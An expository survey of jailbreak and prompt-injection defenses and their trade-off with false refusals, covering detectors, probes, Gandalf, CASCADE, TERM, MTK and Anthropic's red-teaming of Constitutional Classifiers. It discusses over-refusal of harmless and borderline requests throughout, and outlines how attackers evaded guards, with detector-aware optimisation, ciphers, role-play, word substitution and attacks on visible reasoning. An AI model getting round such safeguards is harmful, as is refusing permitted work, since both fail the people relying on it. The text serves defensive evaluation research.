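Cygnet is a closed model that combines Circuit Breakers with other controls. In Zou and colleagues' own automated tests, the average attack success rate was 0.8% for Cygnet and 3.8% for Circuit Breakers alone. But human attackers broke Cygnet more often than they broke Circuit Breakers alone. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

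Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the columns. The human attackers could reply to the model, send several messages and adjust how random its answers were, and the attack programs could not, so the gap reflects human skill, longer conversations and adaptation together. The results still show that a customer with only a chat window and half an hour could often get past these defenses. After removing sensitive material, the team published most of its successes as a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations.

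Circuit Breakers on Llama 3 had a false refusal rate of 6.2% on WildChat. Human attackers had a 51.7% success rate against it, compared with 8.3% for automated attacks. All of these attacks targeted finished models, so the results don't show how many more false refusals a developer would have to accept to stop the human red-teamers.

### Training models to reason about safety

If false refusals come from learning the style of harmful requests, a model might avoid them by considering what a request is for. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took this approach in *Deliberative Alignment*. They first fine-tuned a model on examples in which it works through the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy before answering, with the policy removed from the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the answers with access to the policy. They claimed that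 the trained model resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TARS, which also uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that balances safety against completing the task. Its training prompts include ambiguous requests as well as harmful and harmless ones, to stop the model from learning to refuse too often. This addresses the gap in coverage that made R2D2 refuse to tell stories. The trained models reasoned for longer about ambiguous requests and struck a better balance between safety and refusals. The paper tests robustness with standard attacks such as GCG and PAIR, so it doesn't show how the models would fare against an attack designed to target their reasoning.

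In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that exploits the intermediate reasoning that models display to the user. They report that refusal rates on dangerous requests presented as educational material fell from 98% to below 2%. Reasoning gives a model a better chance of noticing a disguised request, but it also gives an attacker more text to influence.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safe completions, a method that trains models to give the most helpful reply the safety policy allows. The training is based on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the user seems malicious, so a question about a pathogen might get a general explanation without laboratory detail. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reported that it made replies safer and more helpful, especially when the answer could have both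 harmful and harmless uses.

The method should reduce outright refusals almost by design, but a toxicologist who needs the details it leaves out still won't get them. A simple count of refusals would miss this loss, though XSTest's category of partial refusals would capture some of it. Judging each reply separately also doesn't prevent an attacker from combining several safe replies, as Glukhov and colleagues did with split questions. Newer models can still refuse specialists often, as GPT-5.5 did in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design trials, though filters around the model may explain some of those refusals.

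## Laboratory tests of trained detectors

A detector can block a harmless request that the model would have answered. When a developer releases a detector or publishes its design, outside researchers can measure how often this happens and how easily an attacker gets past the detector.

Trained detectors come in two kinds. Fine-tuned text classifiers are language models that someone has trained further on labeled examples, so that they read a prompt and output a verdict. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a large one, while Meta's PromptGuard and the university-built PIGuard are small and fast. The other kind reads the guarded model's activations. The simplest is a linear probe. If the model turns token *j* of a prompt into a list of numbers *x*ⱼ, and *w* is a list of learned weights, then for a prompt of *n* tokens

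score = (1/*n*) × sum over *j* of *w* · *x*ⱼ.

The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. It may also catch coded messages that a small text classifier cannot decode.

### False alarms from trigger words

Many prompt injections tell a model to ignore its instructions, and a classifier trained on them may learn to react to the word "ignore" alone. Protect AI's detector, for example, flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure this kind of over-refusal. They compared word frequencies in injections and ordinary prompts to find words typical of injections, then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, which people then checked.

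The table compares several detectors, including Li and Liu's own, which they first called InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
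| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every injection because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3, which was made to recognize harmful content, almost never raised a false alarm but missed most injections. These two results suggest a trade-off between catching injections and avoiding false alarms, but some detectors did worse on one without doing better on the other. GPT-4o had about as many false alarms as LakeraGuard and caught 26 percentage points more of the injections. However, it took almost eight seconds per prompt, compared with 15 milliseconds for PIGuard.

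Li and Liu reduced the false alarms by retraining their classifier. They fed it each token in its vocabulary individually and noted which ones it classified as attacks, since a single token can hardly be an attack. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch with the sentences included. They also tested the effect of adding 435 injections in underrepresented formats such as tables and log files.

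| Training data | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic plus new injections | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Basic plus harmless sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| All three | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding only injections to the training data helped the classifier catch more attacks but made the trigger-word problem worse. Adding the harmless sentences as well improved it on all three measures over basic training. A standard technique for discouraging shortcuts cut false alarms on NotInject about as much, but the resulting classifier caught only 65.5% of injections. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new sentences, instead of retraining it from scratch, still left it flagging 31.9% of NotInject.

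The gain on NotInject is probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences from the same instructions, so the classifier was trained on sentences much like those it was tested on. But false alarms also fell on the other harmless prompts, which came from unrelated sources.

A detector that relies on single words is also easy to evade, because an attacker can choose other words. Removing this reliance could therefore reduce both false refusals and successful attacks, contrary to what the threshold argument predicts. However, Li and Liu tested only fixed injections. When Nasr and colleagues later tested PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro with adaptive attacks, it failed in most scenarios.

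### Retraining on observed attacks

In Rapid Response, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a detector, Llama Guard 2, to catch attacks it had missed. It guarded GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. They also tried four other ways of learning from the same few attacks. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote text patterns for a filter to match. With one example per attack strategy, these patterns cut the success of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on variants, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher. The fine-tuned detector did best on variants.

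Most of the detector's strength came from training on machine-written imitations of each attack. When the team trained it only on the observed examples, repeated to fill out the dataset, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and variant attacks. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests, though fine-tuning increased them the least. The team plotted attack success across a range of refusal rates, which few studies of detectors do, but used the same attacks at every setting.

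The original Llama Guard 2 could withstand little adaptation. A standard attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers never got past it, but the attack worked once the team changed it to mislead the guard, which is itself a language model and can be swayed by what it reads. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the retraining worked might design attacks to exploit it.

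### JBShield's zero

JBShield uses a model's activations to score how much a prompt resembles plainly harmful requests and, separately, how much it resembles known jailbreaks. It blocks the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its developers reported that GCG attacks adapted to the detector succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that test because the original paper does not describe the adapted attack in enough detail and they found no public code for it. They built their own attack instead, with full access to the model and the detector. On 100 HarmBench requests, a version that ignored the detector succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, while the best detector-aware version succeeded 53.4% of the time. The detector-aware attack averaged a 46.2% success rate across five settings, one of which used JBShield's own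 test prompts.

These rates leave out requests for which the search found no usable candidate. Over all 100 requests, the best success rate is 47%. A simpler version of the attack, aimed only at the detector, also succeeded on 47 of the 100, so knowing the detector seems to have mattered more than the rest of the attack's design. The attack also succeeded 30.7% of the time against a second component of JBShield, which adjusts the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and reran the attack each time. Its success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

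The attack got past JBShield because JBShield blocks a prompt only when both of its scores are high. One score stayed high on every attack prompt, but the attack lowered the other. Requiring both presumably reduces false alarms. If each score wrongly fired on 5% of harmless prompts, independently of the other, requiring both would block only 0.25% of harmless prompts, while blocking on either would refuse 9.75%. Blocking on either score would have caught all of these attack prompts, at least until the attacker adapted again. The re-test doesn't report a false positive rate for JBShield, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the original rule avoided blocking.

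### The rebuilt detector

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes 15 measurements from the model's activations, at three layers and the last five tokens, of how closely they align with a direction associated with refusal. Attack prompts gave combinations of measurements that were rare among both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. If *f* is the list of measurements for a prompt, and *μ* and Σ are the average and covariance for one of those two groups, the prompt's distance from the group is

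*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

This is an ordinary distance adjusted for how much each measurement usually varies and how the measurements vary together. RTV blocks a prompt that is too far from both groups. It deliberately lets typical harmful requests through for the model to refuse, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

The team set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of the calibration prompts. The detector then flagged seven of 100 new harmless instructions, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of everyday tasks, so the detector might wrongly flag borderline questions more often.

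RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield at the 5% setting, and 133 of them (81%) at a 1% false positive rate. When the team built new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, the best succeeded on 7% of requests. The search took 13 times as many steps, because weakening the model's refusal tended to make the measurements abnormal. Extra steps might not have helped much, since most of the successful searches finished early.

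RTV's worst case is probably worse than 7%. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% from AutoDAN, two attacks that write readable text and were not designed to evade it. JBShield caught 77% and 97% of the same prompts, but it had examples of each attack to learn from. An attacker would therefore probably do better to start from a readable jailbreak than from the machine-made strings in the adaptive test, though a prompt that evades the detector may still fail to jailbreak the model. RTV's designers also ran the adaptive test themselves, on a single model. Bailey and colleagues (2024) had already found that attackers can evade leading activation-based detectors by optimizing against them.

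### Google's probes for Gemini

The most detailed figures on linear probes come from a company that deploys AI models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests 16 detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble the everyday work of security staff. The table gives results for six of the detectors. The "security conversations" are harmless exchanges written to look like the start of an attack, and the "story rewrites" are attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story.

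| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Security conversations flagged | Published jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
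| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Most sensitive probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe averages over tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on its score for a long prompt. It missed 99% of attacks buried in prompts that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The second probe uses the same kind of weights but takes the highest value of a moving average, so one suspicious passage is enough to trigger it. It missed under 2% of the buried attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

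Better designs avoided much of this problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, produced a probe that beat the averaging probe on eight of the paper's nine measures. The exception was the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts, which rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. Google's researchers also tried having the chosen probe decide most prompts and send only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

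The story rewrites were less adaptive than the paper's label suggests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt and every detector in the table was tested on the same set. (An earlier version that revised its attempts using feedback had not done significantly better.) The chosen probe still missed 42.5% of the rewrites, compared with 8.6% of short attack requests in plain wording. It missed only 2.4% of published jailbreaks, so a test on those alone would have made it look excellent. The researchers concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". Google has nonetheless deployed probes informed by this work, and Anthropic also uses probes.

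Some of those misses occurred because Google gave heavy weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary prompts when it set the thresholds. A developer more worried about attacks could catch more rewrites with the same probes by choosing different thresholds.

### Whether stronger attacks forced more false refusals

Across all 16 detectors in the Google figures, those that missed fewer story rewrites tended to flag more of the harmless security conversations (the rank correlation between misses and these false alarms was about −0.64). Misses on rewrites had almost no correlation with false alarms on ordinary prompts. This fits the idea that making detectors better at catching disguised attacks leads to more false alarms mainly for people with borderline requests. The evidence is weak because the detectors differ in design as well as sensitivity and, judging from the percentages, there were only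 about 61 security conversations.

Otherwise, these measurements mostly show that the detectors were weak. Li and Liu's retraining and AlphaEvolve's redesign greatly reduced both kinds of error, which would have been unlikely if the earlier detectors had been near the best achievable trade-off. Detectors with more false alarms also did not reliably give better protection. PromptGuard flagged almost every NotInject sentence, yet Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always evaded PromptGuard.

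None of these studies ran the same adaptive attack at two thresholds and recorded false refusals at both. Derya and Sunar came closest, testing the old attack on RTV at two thresholds but the new attack at only one. Repeating the new attack at the 1% setting would have shown how much of RTV's resistance depends on refusing several harmless requests in every hundred.

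## Studies that measure false refusals and adaptive attacks together

Few papers report false refusals and adaptive attack success for the same system at the same threshold. Four papers measure both how well a defense protects and how much it burdens harmless users, but they differ greatly in how hard anyone tried to beat the defense.

### Gandalf's players

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, used an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. Players see each reply and can revise their next attempt, so they adapt to the defense without seeing how it works. An attack succeeds if it extracts the password, so no one has to judge whether a reply is harmful. The team, which works at Lakera, the maker of the LakeraGuard detector, released 279,000 of the players' attacks.

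The team's threat model treats attackers and harmless users separately. Both send prompts in sessions, and an attacker's session ends once an attack works. The two measures are

attacker failure rate = share of attackers' sessions in which every attack fails,

session completion rate = share of harmless sessions in which the defense blocks nothing.

Counting sessions makes small error rates more visible. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts at random, about 5% of ten-prompt sessions contain a block. The developer then maximizes

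(1 − *λ*) × security + *λ* × usability,

where *λ* is the weight on usability. In the earlier invented example, Filter B refused more harmless requests than Filter A but stopped more adaptive attacks. For one-prompt sessions under adaptive attack, B scores higher unless *λ* is above about 0.81. Under static attack, A would win at every *λ*. The formula can choose between defenses when neither dominates, but someone has to set *λ*, and a poor attack still gives the wrong answer.

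Pfister and colleagues found that a defensive system prompt can make a model less useful even when it blocks nothing. The session completion rate doesn't measure this loss, so they suggest also comparing the length of replies with and without the defense.

The study reports that three strategies improve the balance between blocking attacks and avoiding false refusals: restricting the application to a narrow subject, combining several defenses, and using earlier prompts in a session to spot attackers. To combine detectors, it proposes trying every rule that turns their verdicts into a decision to block or allow. There are 256 such rules for three detectors and more than four billion for five. Picking the best rule on recorded attacks doesn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

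The simplest way for a defense to use earlier prompts is to end a session after a set number of flags. Suppose a detector flags 90% of an attacker's prompts and any unflagged one works. An attacker with ten tries succeeds 65% of the time without a limit, but 27% of the time if the session ends at the third flag. A harmless user who sends 20 prompts, each with a 0.5% chance of being flagged, almost never reaches that limit. A toxicologist who sends 20 prompts, each with a 20% chance of being flagged, reaches it 79% of the time. The attacker can also reset the count by opening a new session.

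These results carry over only partly to jailbreaks. Unlike a customer-service bot, a general assistant cannot refuse every question about chemistry. Dangerous knowledge is also harder to filter out of replies than a password.

### Stacked defenses in CASCADE

*CASCADE*, by Luo and Han, is a more systematic test of combined defenses, covering 19 attacks and 15 defenses. It has four steps:

1. They ran the attacks on six undefended models, allowing 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal depending on the type of attack, and kept five effective ones.
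2. They measured how single defenses and combinations changed answers to ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, and kept those that did the least damage.
3. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.
4. They combined the best defenses from different stages and measured security and usefulness again.

Luo and Han did not optimize any of their five attacks against a defense, including the one called "Adaptive", so that name is misleading here. The "Adaptive" attack is a template and string copied from Andriushchenko and colleagues' published code, which Luo and Han sent up to 15 times per goal. It worked on all 100 goals against three of the undefended models. Against Llama 2 it worked on only two, fewer than the seven on which plain harmful requests worked.

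They acknowledge that attacks chosen on undefended models may miss weaknesses in particular defenses, but they were concerned that choosing attacks to suit each defense would look like cherry-picking. Giving each defense its own attacker, all with the same budget, would avoid that problem but require more resources.

The table shows what happened as they stacked defenses. Both columns are relative changes.

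| Defenses | Fall in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Input: PromptGuard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input: the same plus gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Input: the same plus WildGuard | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Input: the same plus a perplexity filter | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Output: Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Output: the same plus WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% |
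| The same plus a self-reminder and a third output guard | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Each added guard stopped more attacks and lowered the score further. Spreading guards across stages was more efficient, since two guards at each end stopped about as many attacks as three input guards and lowered the score less. Some defenses performed poorly, such as RPO, which cut attack success by 2.2% and the AlpacaEval score by 16.3%.

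However, the two columns come from different models, because Luo and Han measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and usefulness on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. This matters little for input guards, which read only the prompt, but more for self-reminders and output guards, whose effects depend on the model.

They then tested three combinations on two newer models, this time taking every measurement on the same model. They used 200 HarmBench goals and counted how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts the models refused.

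| Model | Defenses | Fall in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval score | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Two input guards | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Four guards | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Five guards and a reminder | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two input guards | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Four guards | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
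| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Five guards and a reminder | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |

Without a defense, neither model refused any XSTest prompts. The pair of input guards refused only three but lowered AlpacaEval scores the most, while the larger stacks refused 18 to 20 and hardly changed those scores. Luo and Han conclude that good combinations reduce usefulness only slightly, and describe the refused prompts as extreme boundary cases. But for users who often ask borderline questions, a refusal rate of 8% is a substantial drawback.

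This last test used new goals and models but the same five attacks. It therefore shows that the combinations work on new goals and models, but doesn't show that they withstand an attacker who adapts to them. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such an attacker could do much better.

Luo and Han also cite two earlier comparisons that found no single best defense. Wang and colleagues' survey, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested nine guardrails against nine attacks, and PandaGuard tested nine defenses against 19 attacks. The lack of a single best defense could reflect a trade-off, but it could also mean that each defense misses different attacks, in which case combining them should help.

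### TERM's improvement on both measures

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report a defense that blocks more attacks than the undefended model and also refuses fewer harmless requests. As the model writes, TERM measures how widely its attention spreads over the preceding text and compares this with the spread at the end of the prompt. A lasting increase raises a signal *C* between 0 and 1. TERM then multiplies one layer's contribution to the model's activations by

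*ω* = 1 − *βC*, with a minimum of −1.

With the default *β* of 9, a *C* of 0.11 cancels the layer's contribution and a *C* of 0.22 reverses it. TERM has no blocking threshold, but *β* and the other settings determine how readily it intervenes.

| Model | Attacks blocked, without → with TERM | Harmless requests refused, without → with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
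| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |

The refusal rates are averages over XSTest and OKTest, the latter a set of 300 harmless requests that may trigger superficial safety shortcuts. General ability fell somewhat, with accuracy on school mathematics problems dropping by 2.7 percentage points for Llama and 3.8 for Qwen.

The attacks came from seven published families, including GCG, AutoDAN, ciphers and translation. Dang and colleagues used the same prompts against every defense and designed none of them specifically to defeat TERM. They leave adaptive attacks and attacks over several messages to future work, so their results show the tradeoff between false refusals and jailbreak resistance only for static attacks. An obvious adaptive attack would look for jailbreaks that keep TERM's signal low.

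The false refusal rates may also be too favorable. The paper compares possible settings by their refusal rates on XSTest, which is also part of the final test. Across 12 combinations of *β* and a second setting, XSTest refusals ranged from 1.2% to 6.0%, with a median of 2.4%. The default is the only combination that reached 1.2%, or three prompts out of 250. If the team chose it for that reason, some of its advantage is probably luck. Even if all 12 combinations had a true rate of 2.4%, the best would show 1.2% or less about 85% of the time, assuming independent errors. (The real errors overlap, because every combination faced the same prompts.)

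TERM blocked more attacks on all nine additional models the team tested, but false refusals rose on four of them. On Qwen3 14B, they rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The team ranks results by the percentage of attacks blocked minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, which is equivalent to setting *λ* to one half in Pfister and colleagues' formula. This score can improve even when false refusals rise. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gained 17.5 points although its false refusals rose from 8.7% to 11.7%.

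### MTK under attack by its developers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked their own detector, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer of the guarded model, it ranks the stored prompts by their distance from a new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbors at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to move from harmful neighbors toward harmless ones. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of these average ranks.

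The team gave a GCG attacker full knowledge of the model and detector. The attacker minimized

(1 − *w*) × jailbreak loss + *w* × evasion loss,

where the evasion loss pulled the prompt's activations toward stored harmless examples or, in one version, also pushed them away from harmful ones. On Llama 2, the team tried three versions of this loss at nine weights each, with 1,000 rounds of optimization per attack. It also attacked four other detectors, each with a loss written for that detector. All the thresholds were set to flag 5% of a calibration sample from Dolly, and the detectors flagged 3% to 9% of new harmless prompts.

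| Detector | Llama 2: attacks detected | Llama 2: jailbroken and undetected | Vicuna: attacks detected | Vicuna: jailbroken and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Judging a defense requires measuring false refusals and adaptive attacks together, as this study does, and the other detectors' failure shows that the attack was strong. But the 17% is only an estimate. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 72% of prompts that jailbroke the model by the 24% that MTK missed, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 24%, depending on how they overlap. If each attempt had a 17% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time.

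A better search might also raise the attack's success rate. MTK's ranks give the attacker no usable gradient, so the evasion losses only approximate what MTK measures. Athalye and colleagues found that several image defenses looked robust for a similar reason. A search that used MTK's score directly would not need a gradient. At one setting, the attack on MTK evaded detection 71% of the time but jailbroke the model only 21% of the time, so the main difficulty was doing both at once. Jain and colleagues saw the same difficulty with perplexity filters in 2023, before fluent attacks overcame it.

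Starting from a handwritten template could also help attackers evade detection. On Vicuna, MTK's AUROC was 0.96 for ordinary GCG attacks but 0.84 for Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, which combines such a template with random search. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

The false refusal figures are less convincing. MTK flagged only 2% of borderline prompts from OR-Bench, but the team had removed every prompt that the guarded model refused, arguing that a detector reading the model's activations could not be expected to pass them. That is reasonable for measuring what the detector adds, but users experience refusals from both the model and the detector. If the model refused 14% of a borderline set, as Llama 2 did on XSTest without its system prompt, and MTK flagged 2% of the rest, the whole system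 would refuse about 16%.

MTK also had an advantage on these prompts because 200 of its 800 stored harmless examples came from OR-Bench. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's false alarm rate on real users' chats was two to five times the 5% limit.

### Mismatched thresholds and unreliable judges

MTK's results on static GCG attacks show how much the choice of threshold matters:

| False positive rate | Attacks detected |
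|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

Combining the detection rate from the last row with the false positive rate from the first would describe a detector that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues don't do this, but readers can make the same mistake when they combine figures from different experiments. An AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. MTK has a high average AUROC of 0.94 across ten static attacks and four models, but a company that can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand would miss most of these GCG attacks.

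The judge that decides whether an attack worked can also distort the comparison. Dang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both attacks and false refusals. A judge that labels too many replies as refusals makes attack success look low and false refusals look high, so the defense looks better on one measure and worse on the other. A judge that misses harmful content hidden in a code or metaphor makes the defense look safer without changing the measured rate of false refusals, because ordinary replies contain nothing hidden. Checking only the successful attacks by hand would not reveal this error, so researchers also have to check a sample of the replies that the judge labeled safe.

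### A specification for a joint test

None of the four studies meets all of the following requirements for a sound test of a jailbreak defense:

1. The developer fixes the model, guard text, detectors and thresholds before testing, chooses them on separate data, and reports how many settings it tried.
2. Testers run the complete system on ordinary requests and on borderline requests from the fields it will serve. They count full and partial refusals by any component and check whether the answers got worse. Showing with 95% confidence that a false refusal rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a single refusal.
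3. An independent team attacks the same system, knowing how the defense works. It tries several kinds of attack, including readable ones and conversations over several messages, and reports success at each query budget. Rival defenses face attackers with equal resources.
4. People who don't know which defense produced a reply check samples of both the apparent successes and the apparent failures.
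5. The testers repeat the harmless requests and the attacks at two or more other thresholds, with the attackers adapting afresh each time.
6. The report gives both error rates for each threshold in the same row, with margins of error.

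## Paid red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers come closest to meeting this specification. The company has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers and has measured how much customer traffic the classifiers block. The classifiers guard only against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the results don't extend to other kinds of harm.

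### How Anthropic makes the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and what it should allow. One version blocks information on acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products. It also allows harmful requests outside chemistry, such as hacking, because other safeguards must handle those.

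A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translate and reword this material and put some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds harmless text from contractors and fine-tunes two language models on the collection, one to check inputs and one to check outputs.

Including training examples based on the list of permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%. The team attributes this to the classifier better distinguishing harmless questions from harmful ones. Harmless sentences helped Li and Liu's injection detector in much the same way.

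The system stops a reply once the output classifier's score *s*ₜ at any token *t* passes the threshold, so in practice only the highest score so far matters. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable because the classifier then learns from only one token per reply. The team therefore trains it on

(1 − *ω*) × *s*ₜ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

and raises *ω* from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

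### The robust version and the low-refusal version

The 2025 results are often quoted together, but they come from several systems.

| System | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype | About 44% of traffic | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | No jailbreak answered all ten questions |
| Improved CBRN version | About 1.74% of traffic | Sample of prompts used against the prototype | Under 0.5% attack success |
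| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 10,000 machine-made attacks | 4.4% attack success |
| Public demonstration | Not reported | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten CBRN questions. Participants knew the system's architecture. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed and could usually submit once more. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

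An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the team required equal detail, no report passed on more than five. The team thinks many of the better reports exploited the automatic grader by changing the question into a more innocent one or by drawing out very long replies that happened to match the grader's checklist.

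To estimate how much this partial success would help an attacker, the team imagined a weapons project with many steps, all of which must work. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the guarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, the chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Compared with having full detail on every step, the overall chance of completing a 50-step project falls roughly 36,000-fold by this formula, while the team's simulation gives a median of about 100,000. For ten steps, the formula gives only about an eightfold fall. The steps of a real project wouldn't be independent, and an attacker could ask follow-up questions when something failed.

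The prototype refused 44% of traffic, so its robustness is weak evidence that a usable defense can withstand attack. The team then used an improved training method to build a CBRN version that refused far less. On a 10% sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the prototype's attack success rate was 0.5%, and the improved version's was lower still. But even the model with no classifiers gave a passing answer to only 14% of these prompts. The red-teamers had also written the prompts against the prototype, so the test of the improved version was static, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

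The 0.38-point increase was measured on yet another version, which covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it on attacks that a program had assembled from known techniques and others designed to evade classifiers. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The 4.4% is based on complete replies, but the system shows each reply as the model writes it. In a separate check of 10,000 replies, the classifier blocked 117 (1.17%) only after harmful text had appeared. Counting these as successes would raise the attack success rate to about 5.6% if both figures describe the same attempts.

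No one adapted attacks to the chemical-weapons version, which had the low refusal rate, before the first paper appeared. The robust version was a different system, so the paper doesn't establish that either version was both robust and low in refusals.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to spend a week trying to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The announcement doesn't specify which version of the classifiers was used, but the subject and date suggest the low-refusal one. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

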